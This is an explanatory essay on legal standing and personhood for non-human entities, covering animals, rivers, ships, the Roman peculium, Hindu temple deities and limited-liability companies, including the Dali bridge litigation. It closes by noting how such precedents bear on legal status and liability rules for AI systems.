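# Legal standing for new kinds of entities: the historical precedents, their costs, and what they imply for AI

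## What legal standing is and how its costs can be counted

Legal standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. A legal person is anything, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Living adults are the standard example of both, but courts also hear suits in the names of companies, trusts, ships and infants, and several countries have given rights or representation in court to rivers or to nature as a whole. Legislatures now face the question of whether AI systems should have any such status. Some US states, beginning with Idaho in 2022, have answered it in advance with nonpersonhood statutes, which forbid treating a named kind of entity as a legal person.

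### Protection, standing, personhood and moral status

People arguing about animals, rivers and machines often confuse legal protection, standing, legal personhood and moral status. A dog in Utah, a fuel company and New Zealand's Whanganui River show that an entity can have some of these without the others.

| | Does a law protect it? | Can it sue in its own name? | Is it a legal person? | Does it have moral status? |
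|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in Utah | Yes, through cruelty law | No | No | Most people think so, because it can suffer |
| Fuel company | Yes, through property and contract law | Yes, if it can show an injury | Yes | Doubtful, apart from the people in it |
| Whanganui River | Yes, through its own statute | Yes, through its guardian | Yes | Depends on what one takes a river to be |

Utah makes it a crime to torture a dog or to leave it without necessary food, water, care or shelter. Matthew Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, argues that these duties exist for the animal's own sake and so amount to rights. The dog has no part in enforcing them, because a prosecutor brings the case on behalf of the state. A 2024 Utah statute also bars the state's courts and agencies from recognising any animal as a legal person.

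American wildlife law has the same gap between protection and standing. The Endangered Species Act protects animals, but it gives the right to sue to "any person", and its definition of a person lists individuals, companies, trusts and public bodies, but no animals. A lawyer sued over Navy sonar in the name of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins, and in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because animals don't fit that definition.

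An entity has moral status if it matters morally in its own right, whatever the law provides. Enslaved people had full moral status while American law denied them nearly every benefit of personhood. A fuel company has those benefits, although few people think that anything can hurt it. It is less clear whether the Whanganui River has moral status. New Zealand's statute describes it as a spiritual as well as a physical entity, and Visa Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, observes that anyone who accepts this description will probably credit the river with interests, while the conclusion is less obvious on a secular view. The river's guardian has the same powers either way, so a parliament can grant legal personhood without settling the moral question. Kurki distinguishes intrinsic reasons for granting it (the entity deserves personhood) from instrumental ones (personhood does something useful,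 often for somebody else). Companies have personhood for instrumental reasons, while campaigners for animals mostly give intrinsic ones.

### Two theories of the legal person

The American jurist John Chipman Gray wrote in 1909 that a person, in the technical legal sense, is "a subject of legal rights and duties". He added that having only rights or only duties was enough. Most lawyers still hold roughly this view, which Kurki calls orthodox. Its great advantage is simplicity, because anything with even one right or duty counts as a legal person.

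The orthodox view of legal personhood conflicts with legal practice under either of two rival theories of rights. Under the interest theory, someone holds a right when another's duty serves their interests. Utah's dogs would then hold rights and count as legal persons, which courts refuse to accept. Under the will theory, a right is a power to enforce or waive another's duty. Infants have no such power, so they would hold no rights and would not be legal persons, yet every Western legal system treats them as persons.

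Defenders of the orthodox view can revise it in several ways. One is to require both rights and duties, as a New York court did in 2014 when it refused personhood to a chimpanzee, but infants would fail that test too. Another is to define a person as anything the law has declared capable of holding rights. Kurki replies with an imaginary woman, Solveig, who may own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She can hold rights in private law, yet it would be strange to call her a legal person. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel offers a more promising revision, which counts only holders of fundamental rights as persons.

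Kurki's own answer is the bundle theory. Personhood, he argues, resembles ownership: it is a cluster of separate entitlements and liabilities, which he calls incidents. Some of them are passive and require no ability to act:

- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
- the capacity to own property and to benefit from contracts and similar special rights
- freedom from being someone else's property
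- standing, the status of victim in criminal law, and the capacity to suffer harm that the law will compensate

The active incidents are the power to exercise all this without a representative, for example by signing a contract, and responsibility for one's own crimes and wrongs. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. An infant has only the passive incidents. Enslaved people in the United States could be tried for crimes, an active incident, but lacked most of the passive ones.

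Kurki concedes a weakness in the bundle theory, which is that it draws no sharp line between persons and everything else. It still describes existing law better than the orthodox view does, because it can accommodate slaves, infants and dogs without contradiction. It is also more useful to anyone drafting a statute.

If the incidents of legal personhood can be granted separately, a legislature can grant only the ones it needs. Utah lets owners leave money in trust for a pet's care, which gives the animal something close to property, but the state has not added standing or freedom from ownership. A parliament could likewise let a river sue over pollution while leaving its bed privately owned. Using the word "person" without specifying the incidents is riskier, because it can confer many of them at once. In the 1880s the US Supreme Court read "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee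 of equal protection to include corporations, and a long line of further claims followed. Blanket bans are vague in a similar way. Liebman points out that a law against "granting personhood" leaves judges to guess which incidents it forbids.

The law can grant some incidents of legal standing and withhold others, but some are of little use alone. A duty to pay damages has no effect unless the entity can own something to pay with. A right that nobody can sue to enforce protects the entity only if prosecutors choose to act.

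### Acting for an entity that cannot speak

Infants, dogs and rivers cannot instruct a lawyer, so a representative, a human or body with authority to act for the entity, has to do it for them. Kurki explains the mechanism with an infant, Lauri, and his guardian, Maria. A guardian is a representative who speaks and decides for an entity in its interest. Lauri has rights and duties under his own name. Maria signs and sues in his name, and she owes him a duty to administer his rights and duties for his benefit. If tax falls due on land that Lauri owns, Maria has to see that it is paid. If someone else replaces her as guardian, that task passes to the successor, but Lauri still owns the land and any lawsuit is still in his name.

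Common-law countries often put a child's property in a trust, where a trustee holds the property and must manage it for a beneficiary. Most civil-law countries have no trusts and instead let the child own the property directly, while giving an adult the power to administer it. Under both methods, the child benefits from the property and someone else controls it. Utah's pet trusts use the first method, with a dog as the beneficiary.

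A company also needs representatives, since it can act only through directors and staff, but its owners can tell those people what they want. A river's guardian has nobody to ask, and so can't in any ordinary sense follow the rule in the UN convention on disability rights, which now puts a disabled adult's will above other people's view of that adult's best interests. The guardian must decide what is good for the river, and somebody else must choose the guardian and check the work. The lawyer in *Cetacean Community* had appointed himself. If any volunteer may do that, several could come forward with opposite ideas of what whales need.

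A legislature can also leave the river's own status unchanged and create a separate legal person, such as a management body, to look after the river. Kurki calls this indirect personhood. He thinks the two forms may work similarly in practice, though their symbolism differs.

### The American test for standing

Article III of the US Constitution confines the federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has drawn a three-part test from those words. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to that plaintiff, and actual or imminent (injury in fact). The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury (causation), and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it (redressability).

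Standing is easy to show when the injury is lost money. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California rules that made carmakers sell more electric vehicles. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the producers' injury was a fall in fuel sales, which the rules caused by reducing demand, and striking down the rules would probably restore some of those sales. The producers won on standing by seven votes to two.

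Injury can also be less tangible. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general had demanded that an incorporated charity hand over donors' names. Lower courts saw no injury until a state judge enforced the demand. The justices unanimously held that the charity could sue in its own name at once, because the demand itself already discouraged people from giving.

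A plaintiff who passes this test also needs a law that authorises the suit. The whales in *Cetacean Community* lost because Congress had not authorised animals to sue. The judges saw no reason why Article III would stop Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name, any more than it stops suits by companies, ships or infants. But Congress cannot waive the injury requirement, so an American statute for animals or rivers would have to rest on harm to the animal or the river.

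Without such a statute, people who want to defend a river in federal court must show harm to themselves. In 2000 the Supreme Court granted standing to plaintiffs who had given up fishing, camping and swimming because of a company's discharges. *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) read that line of cases narrowly. A preservation society had sued to stop the new White House ballroom, relying on one member, a historian of architecture who expected to see the building about once a month. Five justices held that distaste for a building is not a concrete injury, even for an expert. Four dissented, and Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the Court had earlier accepted the wish to look at a crocodile as a valid interest. In this interim order, the Court found only that the society was likely to lose on standing.

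In *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the legal scholar Michael Dorf says the approach is perverse for laws that aim to keep people away from nature. He writes that someone with firm plans to approach polar bears may sue to protect them, while someone who cares about the bears but leaves them alone may not. The majority worried that a looser rule would let nearly everyone challenge nearly every government action. Dorf answers that Congress can adjust the courts' jurisdiction if suits multiply, and that almost no other constitutional democracy has such strict limits. Giving the bears themselves standing would avoid this dispute, provided that someone had the authority to speak for them.

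### Five kinds of burden

A new legal status can place costs on people who already hold rights. These burdens come in five kinds.

Compliance costs are what people spend to meet their duties toward the entity. Utah's dog owners buy food and provide shelter. A factory on a river with enforceable rights may have to treat its waste or move.

Public money pays for guardians, inspectors, prosecutors, judges and restoration funds. Only the spending that legal standing adds counts as its cost. For example, if a state already employed inspectors on a river before making it a legal person, their existing wages are not part of that cost.

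Litigation and delay can be expensive even when a court never decides the main question in a case. First Choice received its subpoena in 2023, and the ruling of April 2026 decided only that its lawsuit could go ahead. In the ballroom case, a judge ordered a halt to most above-ground construction on March 31, 2026. An appeals court suspended the order about two and a half weeks later, on April 17, and upheld it on August 7. The Supreme Court blocked the order again on August 31. Roberts wrote in his dissent that construction had gone ahead briskly for most of a year. Both sides still litigated for months, and officials swore that each day of delay would weaken the president's protection. Both plaintiffs were organisations of a familiar kind, so neither suit resulted from a new legal status, but they give an idea of what one contested claim involves.

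Some losses stay with third parties because the entity that caused the harm cannot pay or does not have to. Utah does not hold children under five liable for negligence, so the injured person bears the loss unless an adult was also at fault. The problem is larger with companies because of limited liability, the rule that when a company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose at most what they put into it. An entity with too little property to pay for the harm it has caused is called judgment-proof, and its victim may collect nothing even if a court finds it liable.

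Political influence is the hardest burden to measure because any harm it does isn't recorded in financial accounts. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down restrictions on corporate election spending, ruling that they violated corporations' freedom of speech. If such spending sways elections or legislators, voters without comparable money lose some of their influence.

### Why benefits need their own column

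The burden on everyone else should be reported separately from the benefit to the entity, because a single net figure can hide both. A dog's food is a cost to the owner and a gain to the dog, and subtracting one from the other might leave a figure near zero. The two also lack a common unit, since the owner's spending is measured in dollars and the dog's relief from hunger is not. Separate reporting also helps when people disagree about whether an entity can benefit. People who doubt that a river has interests will count no benefit to it, but they can agree with everyone else about what its guardian costs.

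The benefits of a company's legal status are also odd to count, for a different reason. The gains that justify the status go to investors, customers and employees, and it was never granted for the company's own benefit, if a company can be said to benefit at all.

Burdens and benefits can also occur without each other. When a court dismisses a suit over a polluted river for lack of standing, both sides have paid their lawyers and the river is no cleaner. A pet trust may keep a dog comfortable for years at the expense only of the owner who set it up and the heirs who would otherwise have received the money.

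## Early cases: the Roman slave's fund, the ship and the temple deity

Lawyers attached debts and property to things other than free adults long before the modern company existed. Roman law used a fund that slaves managed, maritime law used ships, and Hindu law used temple deities. Of the three, only the deity could own anything. All three arrangements mainly benefited others: masters and traders for the fund, accident victims for the ship, and donors and worshippers for the deity.

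### A fund in a slave's hands

Roman law treated slaves as property, and whatever a slave earned or bought belonged to the master. Many masters set aside a fund, the *peculium*, and let a slave run it as a business. It could include cash, goods, a workshop and other slaves. The master still owned all of it and could take it back.

At first, a merchant who sold to such a slave on credit had nobody to sue. A slave could not be a defendant, and a slave's promises did not bind the master. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of Rome's civil courts, closed this gap by allowing a suit against the master that reached only as far as the fund:

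1. The merchant sued the master for the slave's unpaid debt.
2. The judge valued the fund as it stood at the time of judgment, adding back anything the master had removed in bad faith.
3. The judge subtracted whatever the slave owed the master.
4. The master paid the merchant up to the amount that remained.

Suppose the fund held 10,000 sesterces and the slave owed the master 4,000. A merchant with a claim for 9,000 would collect 6,000 and lose the other 3,000. A second merchant who won a judgment later would get nothing, because the first successful claimant had priority.

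The limit applied only while the master stayed out of the slave's dealings. A master who ordered a transaction, or who put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship, owed the full debt. A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost his priority over the other creditors and had to share the trading stock among all of them in proportion to their claims.

The peculium protected masters, who could profit from a slave's business without risking the rest of their property, and traders, who would otherwise have had no claim. It gave the enslaved person no rights. A slave could not sue to keep the fund, and although many slaves used one to buy their freedom, they needed the master's consent. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master could either pay the victim or hand over the slave. Merchants bore the unpaid part of a debt, but they could refuse credit or ask for security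 beforehand.

### Suing the ship

In American maritime law, a collision caused by bad navigation gives the victim a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that survives its sale. The victim sues the ship by name, and a federal marshal arrests it, which keeps it in port. The owner can free it by posting a bond, often an insurer's promise to pay, which replaces the ship as security. If nobody posts one, the court can sell the ship, pay the claimants from the proceeds and give the buyer a title free of earlier liens. The victim doesn't have to pursue an owner who may live overseas and have nothing else within the court's reach.

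A ship can be liable even when its owner did nothing wrong. On July 15, 1863, the British steamship China, leaving New York for Liverpool, sank the brig Kentucky near Sandy Hook. New York law had compelled the captain to take a licensed pilot, the crew obeyed the pilot's orders, and the pilot's gross mismanagement caused the collision. In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable anyway. Its liability came from maritime law, which put a lien on the ship itself, not from the rule that makes employers answer for their servants.

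English courts had reached the opposite result. They held a ship liable only if its owners were, and the fault of a compulsory pilot excused both. An earlier English judge, Sir William Scott, had pointed out the practical difficulty that victims can't always get their money from a pilot.

The American rule moved the loss from the Kentucky's owners to the China's owners, although neither group had been at fault. Under John Chipman Gray's definition, its duties alone would make the liable ship a legal person. But the ship had no guardian, and nobody had to consider what was good for it. The owners came to court to defend their own money.

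### The 1851 cap and the Dali

A suit against a ship alone can yield no more than the ship is worth. A claimant who sues the owner personally might collect far more, but the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 restricts that. The present version, *General limit of liability* in the U.S. Code, caps the owner's liability at the value of the vessel and its pending freight (its earnings from the voyage). Courts use the ship's value after the accident and exclude the owner's insurance on it, so victims may recover almost nothing if the ship sinks.

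The owner's liability is capped only if the fault occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge". For a company, this roughly means that senior managers neither took part in the fault nor knew of it. The limit on a Roman master's liability had a similar condition, and both rules favour an owner who stays uninvolved and uninformed.

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. Its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, went to federal court six days later. They denied all fault and asked for the cap in case the court disagreed. Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine's *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) contains this calculation:

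| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the ship before the accident | $90.00 million |
| Less estimated repairs | −$28.00 million |
| Less estimated salvage | −$19.50 million |
| Value after the accident | $42.50 million |
| Plus freight (36 days at $32,500) | +$1.17 million |
| **Cap sought** | **$43.67 million** |

An insurer promised to cover a judgment up to that sum, with 6% annual interest. The companies also asked the judge to halt all other suits against them and to divide the money in proportion among the claimants who proved their cases. A separate rule can raise the share for deaths and injuries to $420 per ton of the ship, or about $40 million for the Dali.

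The Maritime Executive's *Baltimore Boxship's Owner Tries to Limit Liability to $44 Million* reported early estimates of $2 billion to $4 billion for the total loss. The federal government claimed $103.08 million for its response to the collapse, more than twice the cap, and the companies agreed to pay $101.98 million of it, according to the Justice Department's October 2024 announcement, *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. The bridge's insurer, which had paid Maryland $350 million, later settled with the companies for the same amount, The Maritime Executive reported. Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026.

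The federal and Maryland settlements total about $2.35 billion, or 54 times the cap. Had the cap covered both claims, a proportional division would have paid less than two cents on the dollar, even if no other claimant had received anything.

The companies probably agreed to pay so much because they might have lost the cap at trial. Federal investigators had traced the blackout to a single loose wire and concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable, though they also faulted the shipbuilder, Hyundai. Maryland settled because it had examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it could not get more from them, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026).

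It is unclear whether $2.25 billion will cover the state's losses. The Maritime Executive's *Maryland Plans to Replace its Contractor for Key Bridge Reconstruction* reports that early estimates for a new bridge were about $1.8 billion, and that the state refused to pay the contractor's later figure of about $5 billion.

No court has decided whether the companies were entitled to the cap. Judge James Bredar postponed the June 2026 trial indefinitely after a run of late settlements, including some with the workers' families. The terms of the families' settlements are not public, according to Kunzelman (2026), *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*. By August, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the 54 original claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*.

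On August 25 Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims under a 1927 Supreme Court precedent, not the 1851 Act. The precedent bars claims for economic losses from negligence unless the accident also damaged the claimant's own property. Longshoremen who lost work, a sugar refiner, and a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their berth all lost their claims under that rule, and would have done so even without the Act's cap. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, lists the surviving claims: the city's for a water main under the river, the county's for its waterways and shoreline, and four for damaged cargo.

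The cap could still matter to these claimants. Federal prosecutors indicted two Synergy companies in May 2026. Both pleaded not guilty, and a judge has scheduled the trial for October 2027, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse*. Lawyers for the city and county argue that a conviction would rule out the cap, as The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* reported.

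Hyundai, the shipbuilder, may also bear some of the cost. Maryland has agreed to pursue Hyundai, keep the first $50 million it recovers and split the rest equally with the two ship companies, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). The companies' own suit against Hyundai failed in a Pennsylvania federal court, and they have appealed (Law360, *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*).

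### The deity as owner

A Hindu donor who founds a temple can dedicate land to its deity, and Indian courts then treat the deity as the owner. A manager, called a shebait, looks after the worship, collects the rents, and signs and sues on the deity's behalf. Courts often compare the deity to a child who never comes of age, and the shebait may sell or mortgage the land only out of necessity or for the deity's clear benefit.

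The comparison with a child's guardian is imperfect because a shebait often has a personal stake. The office can pass by inheritance, and may include a right to live on the property or share in the offerings. A shebait may therefore gain from a decision that harms the deity's estate.

*Mullick v. Mullick* (1925) concerned such a conflict. Members of a Calcutta family took turns as shebaits of a household deity, and one wanted to move the image to his own house for his turn. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, held that the deity was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, and that the family could not treat the image as mere movable property. The judges said that the deity's own will about its location should be respected. Because every shebait in the case had an interest in where the image was kept, they sent the case back so that a disinterested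 next friend, a person who conducts a lawsuit for someone unable to do so, could represent the deity.

A court can also remove a shebait for misconduct, and worshippers can bypass one who fails to act. In *Bishwanath v. Sri Thakur Radha Ballabhji* (1967), a shebait had improperly transferred temple property and did not want to undo the transfer. The Supreme Court of India let a worshipper sue in the deity's name to recover the property. This protects the endowment, but anyone who buys land from a shebait has to find out whether the sale was necessary, and may lose the land years later if it was not.

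The buyer in *Bumper Development v. Commissioner of Police* (1991) had even less warning. A labourer in Tamil Nadu, India, had dug up a bronze figure of the god Shiva near a ruined temple. It passed through several dealers, and in 1982 a Canadian company, Bumper Development, bought it in good faith in London for £250,000. The police seized it while it was at the British Museum for conservation.

The temple then claimed the bronze through a custodian appointed under Tamil Nadu law. England's Court of Appeal allowed the claim because the temple was a legal person in India, although the court accepted that an English temple could not have sued in this way. It also found that the temple had a better title than Bumper. The bronze went back to India, and Bumper could only seek its money back from the seller.

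Far more people had a stake in the Ayodhya judgment of 2019. The Supreme Court of India had to decide who owned about 1,500 square yards of land that many Hindus regard as the birthplace of the god Ram. A mosque had stood there since the sixteenth century. In 1989 a retired judge sued on behalf of two plaintiffs, the deity Ram and the birthplace itself, as their next friend. A crowd demolished the mosque in 1992.

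A Hindu religious order, the Nirmohi Akhara, objected that only the deity's shebait could sue, and that the order was the shebait. The Court found that it was not. The Court added that a next friend may act when a deity has no lawful shebait, or when the shebait acts against the deity's interests. If an opponent disputes the next friend's good faith or fitness, the court must investigate. These rules partly answer the worry that any volunteer could speak for an entity that can't choose its own lawyer.

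The Court recognised the deity as a legal person but not the land at the birthplace. It reasoned that personhood attaches to the donor's religious purpose, which the image embodies, so an endowment survives the destruction of its image. Recognising the land as a person would have gone much further, because nobody else could then have owned it and every rival claim would have failed on that ground alone. In 2017 an Indian high court had borrowed from deity law to declare the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons.

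The Court therefore weighed both sides' evidence of worship and possession and awarded the whole site for a temple under a new trust. The Sunni Waqf Board lost its claim to the site on behalf of Muslims, although the Court held that the demolition of the mosque had been unlawful. In compensation, the Court ordered the government to give the board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

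## The business company and limited liability, 1811 to 2026

A business company owns property in its own name, as a temple deity does in India. Its owners risk only a limited sum, as a Roman master did when his slave traded using a fund. Before the nineteenth century, a business usually needed a charter from a ruler or a legislature to have both features. By 1900 almost anyone in Britain or the United States could get both by filing papers. The people whom companies injured were by then bearing part of the cost of limited liability.

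### From special charters to registration

In the early United States, a business could become a corporation only if a state legislature passed a special act. General incorporation laws replaced the special act with a routine administrative procedure. The best-known early example, New York's act of 1811, let five or more people form a manufacturing company with capital of up to $100,000 and a life of 20 years by filing a certificate. Hilt's *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* found that several states had such laws much earlier than historians had thought, and that many of the laws regulated the new companies strictly.

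New York's act covered only certain industries, such as textiles and glass. *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* argues that legislatures used these early laws as industrial policy, to promote particular goods. Lamoreaux's figures in *Manufacturing companies chartered in New York* fit that view. From 1811 to 1814, the state chartered 91 manufacturers under general laws, 74 of them in textiles, and only 26 by special act. The annual number peaked at 39 in 1814, when war with Britain had cut off imports, and fell to one by 1819. According to Haviland, a New York lawyer who published a guide to the state's company laws in 1890, the state opened general incorporation to nearly every kind of business in 1875 and to any lawful business in 1887.

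Incorporation did not always bring limited liability. Massachusetts held shareholders in manufacturing companies liable for all of their company's debts until 1830, and New York held them liable for an additional amount roughly equal to the value of their shares.

Britain introduced incorporation by registration and limited liability separately. Before 1844 large manufacturers had trouble getting charters, so they traded as unincorporated companies with transferable shares, and each shareholder was liable for all the debts. By 1844 almost 1,000 such companies existed, some with thousands of shareholders, according to *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991). An act of that year let them incorporate by registration but kept unlimited liability. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 limited shareholders' liability in companies that had at least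 25 shareholders and met some capital requirements. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1856 reduced the minimum to seven shareholders and dropped most of the capital requirements. A company with limited liability had to put "Limited" in its name to warn anyone who gave it credit.

*Salomon v Salomon* (1897) tested whether a single trader could get limited liability by turning his business into a company. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company for about £39,000. He took 20,001 shares, and his wife, daughter and four sons took one each to make up the seven members. The company also owed him £10,000 of the price as a loan secured on its assets. When the company failed, the secured debt used up what was left and the ordinary trade creditors got nothing. The liquidator argued that the company was merely Salomon under another name, so Salomon should pay its debts.

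The Court of Appeal agreed with the liquidator, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed its decision. The judges held that the company, once registered, was a different person from Salomon, however few shares his family held. He could therefore be its owner, its manager and its best-protected lender at the same time. Lord Watson pointed out that the creditors could have looked up the company's shares and loans before they dealt with it.

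### Two kinds of asset separation

If Anna owns a third of a bakery company and stops paying her own debts, her bank can take her shares, but it can't seize the ovens or force the company to sell them. If the bakery fails, its flour supplier can claim the ovens but not Anna's house. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, call the protection of the ovens "affirmative asset partitioning" and the protection of the house, which is limited liability, "defensive asset partitioning".

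Limited liability is much better known, but Hansmann and Kraakman think the essential job of company law is to protect the company's property, such as a bakery's ovens, from its shareholders' personal creditors. Private contracts could do most of the rest. A supplier can agree to claim only against the company's property, and many British companies wrote such terms into their contracts before 1855. But to protect its ovens by contract, the bakery would need the consent of every shareholder's present and future creditors, which no business with many owners could get.

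The protection also helps the supplier. Creditors of Anna and her fellow shareholders cannot claim the bakery's ovens ahead of the supplier, so the supplier can study the bakery's finances and ignore the shareholders'. A Roman trader had no such assurance about a slave's fund.

The strength of this protection varies. In some partnerships, a bankrupt partner's creditors can force the firm to close, although the firm's own creditors have first claim on its assets. A charitable trust gives more protection than a company, because a beneficiary's creditors cannot take even the beneficiary's interest. A beneficiary can therefore go through bankruptcy and keep receiving the benefits.

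Contracts can limit the owners' liability to suppliers and lenders, but not to a stranger whom the bakery's van runs over. Only the law can protect Anna's house from that person's claim.

### Why lenders can protect themselves and accident victims cannot

A bank that lends to a limited company can charge more interest, take security or insist that the owners guarantee the loan personally. Accident victims can't, because they don't choose which company injures them. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore argued in 1991 that limited liability should remain for claims by people who deal with a company knowingly, but end for claims by people who could not have assessed the risk and declined it.

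Some creditors, such as small suppliers and employees, are hard to classify because they have contracts but little power to negotiate. In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon uses behavioural economics to argue that shareholders gain at the expense of contract creditors as well.

How much a victim loses depends on the liability rule. Suppose a company has no debts and has assets of 1 million, all paid in by shareholders. It then causes harm of 5 million.

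| Rule | From the company | From shareholders | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 1 million | 0 | 20% |
| Double liability (shareholders owe their stake a second time) | 1 million | up to 1 million | up to 40% |
| Proportional unlimited liability, all shareholders solvent | 1 million | 4 million | 100% |
| Proportional unlimited liability, holders of a quarter of the shares cannot pay | 1 million | 3 million | 80% |

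Under the proportional rule, someone with 10% of the shares owes 10% of the 4 million shortfall, or 400,000. Partners normally face a harsher rule, joint and several liability, which would let the victims collect the whole 4 million from one rich shareholder.

Secured loans make limited liability worse for victims. If a bank held a 600,000 mortgage on this company's assets, the bank would be paid first and the victims would share the remaining 400,000, or 8% of their losses.

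Limited liability can also lead to more accidents. Suppose the company could spend 60,000 on a safety device that would remove a 2% chance of the accident. The device would prevent an expected loss of 100,000, so it is worth buying overall. But the owners can lose only their 1 million, so it would save them an expected 20,000, and they do better without it. For the same reason, an owner with several dangerous businesses may put each in its own small company.

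### What American polluters did after 1998

Evidence that owners respond to these incentives comes from American pollution law. A 1980 statute known as Superfund makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay for the cleanup. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which a subsidiary may be unable to afford. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when its parent company had to pay instead. Seven held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if it had the power to. The others generally required some abuse of the company form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now pays only if it has abused the company form or ran the polluting site itself.

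The ruling gave parent companies new protection in about half the country and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two parts of the country.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparison plants. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15–17%. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra waste seems to have come from spending less on prevention. The increase was concentrated in the financially weaker subsidiaries, where the parent's liability mattered most.

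This is strong evidence because the ruling came from outside the companies and affected otherwise similar plants differently. The plants reported their own emissions, but an official audit found the figures accurate to within 3% in most industries. Akey and Appel measured pounds of waste and did not estimate illnesses or cleanup costs. Their result also concerns parent companies, which can order a subsidiary to buy cleaner equipment, whereas a person with 50 shares in a chemical company cannot order it to do so.

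### Bank shareholders who owed their stake twice

From the 1860s to 1937, American law imposed double liability on shareholders in national banks. When a bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares. Tufts and Tufts (2021) report in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* that the officials who wound up failed banks demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52%. At that rate, the victims in the example above would recover about 30% of their losses instead of 40%.

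Depositors and other unsecured creditors received $593 million of the $943 million they were owed, or 63%. Without the shareholders' payments, and with everything else unchanged, they would have received about 53%.

Collection rates ranged from 16% in the District of Columbia to 85% in Delaware. Some insiders "sold" their shares to associates who could not pay, on the understanding that the seller remained the real owner. Others disputed who owned the shares when the bank closed. Shareholders could not avoid liability by using a holding company, because officials could collect from the holding company's own shareholders. Congress had not specified how to enforce the liability, so settling such questions took many Supreme Court cases.

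Double liability may have helped most at banks that never failed. Bank managers often owned many of the shares, so the rule gave them good reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay everyone. More than 40% of all national banks chartered by 1937 had closed voluntarily. Tufts and Tufts note that the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, who wrote the standard history of double liability in 1992, are among those who credit the rule for these closures. This is plausible, but banks may also have closed because business was poor or because they preferred a state charter, and the total doesn't separate these reasons.

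Double liability did not drive investors away from early American banks. Bodenhorn (2015) found that it was associated with more concentrated shareholdings but had little effect on how easily the shares traded. Congress introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933 and then phased out double liability. Romano, Enriques and Macey, in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, propose a new version for institutions whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

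### California without limited liability

California applied proportional unlimited liability to ordinary companies from 1849 until 1931. Someone who owned 1% of a company owed 1% of its unpaid debts, however large. If limited liability is worth a great deal to investors, share prices should have risen when the state adopted it. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein, 2003) found no such rise. An earlier working paper, *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein, 2000), found at best weak evidence that the change affected how many companies people formed.

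The way lenders set interest rates probably explains part of this result. If they had been charging Californian companies less because shareholders were liable for the debts, ending that liability would have raised interest rates and cancelled the shareholders' gain. Liability for accidents played little part, since lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a big company hardly existed in 1931. California's experience is therefore good evidence that companies can raise money without limited liability, but we can infer little from it about how investors would react to unlimited liability for a modern oil spill or asbestos claim.

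If shareholders gained so little, somebody else must have wanted the change. *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (Weinstein 2005) points to lawyers, and a committee of the state bar had drafted the new code. According to *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008), American Express adopted limited liability only in 1965 and was apparently the last publicly traded company in the country to do so.

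### The dispute over ending limited liability for accidents

Defenders of limited liability usually argue that large investments would have been impossible without it. In a popular version of this argument, *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) says that unlimited liability made people unwilling to invest in a business they did not control, so companies stayed small until the law changed. Scherer suggests that a similar limit might one day encourage the development of AI systems that learn after they are sold.

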